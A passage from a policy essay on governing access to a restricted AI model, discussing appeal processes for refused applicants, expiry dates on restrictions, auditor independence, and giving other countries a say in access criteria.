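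Appeals have to be both fast and careful. If a head start lasts six months, a two-month appeal uses up a third of it. But wrongly admitting an applicant can do a lot of damage. Suppose an appeal body admits 60 trustworthy applicants whom the developer wrongly refused, along with two who misuse the model. In the previous section's invented example, an honest user prevents $1 million in losses and a dishonest one causes $50 million. At those values, the appeals would prevent $60 million in losses and cause $100 million. The appeal body would therefore need to vet applicants at least as well as the developer does.

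An expiry date requires whoever imposed a restriction to justify keeping it. If the order of 12 June had been set to expire after two weeks unless officials renewed it with reasons, they would have had to explain by 26 June why Fable 5 should stay offline. When a developer imposes the restriction, an expiry date is more useful if the developer must also report what defenders have repaired in the meantime. Otherwise, the developer can keep renewing the restriction indefinitely by citing the same danger.

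Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the December accord nonbinding. The accord provides for a kind of independent review, but the companies hire the auditors and draw the committees from their own boards. An auditor paid from a common fund, whom no single developer could dismiss, would be more independent. The government needs outside review as well, because the export office and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department. Rozenshtein argues that Congress will have to set standards and a process if officials are going to switch models on and off. A law could also give refused applicants the right to go to court, a right the June order withholds.

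American elections and courts give a hospital in India little control over who gets early access. India's government could get a seat on the body that sets the criteria, or at least a right to object to a decision and receive a written answer within days. Giving every country a veto would be a mistake, because one government could then keep a useful tool from defenders everywhere else. Even a right to object would require American officials to share some of their reasoning with countries they spy on, so they would probably offer it to close allies first and leave out many of the countries least able to protect themselves.
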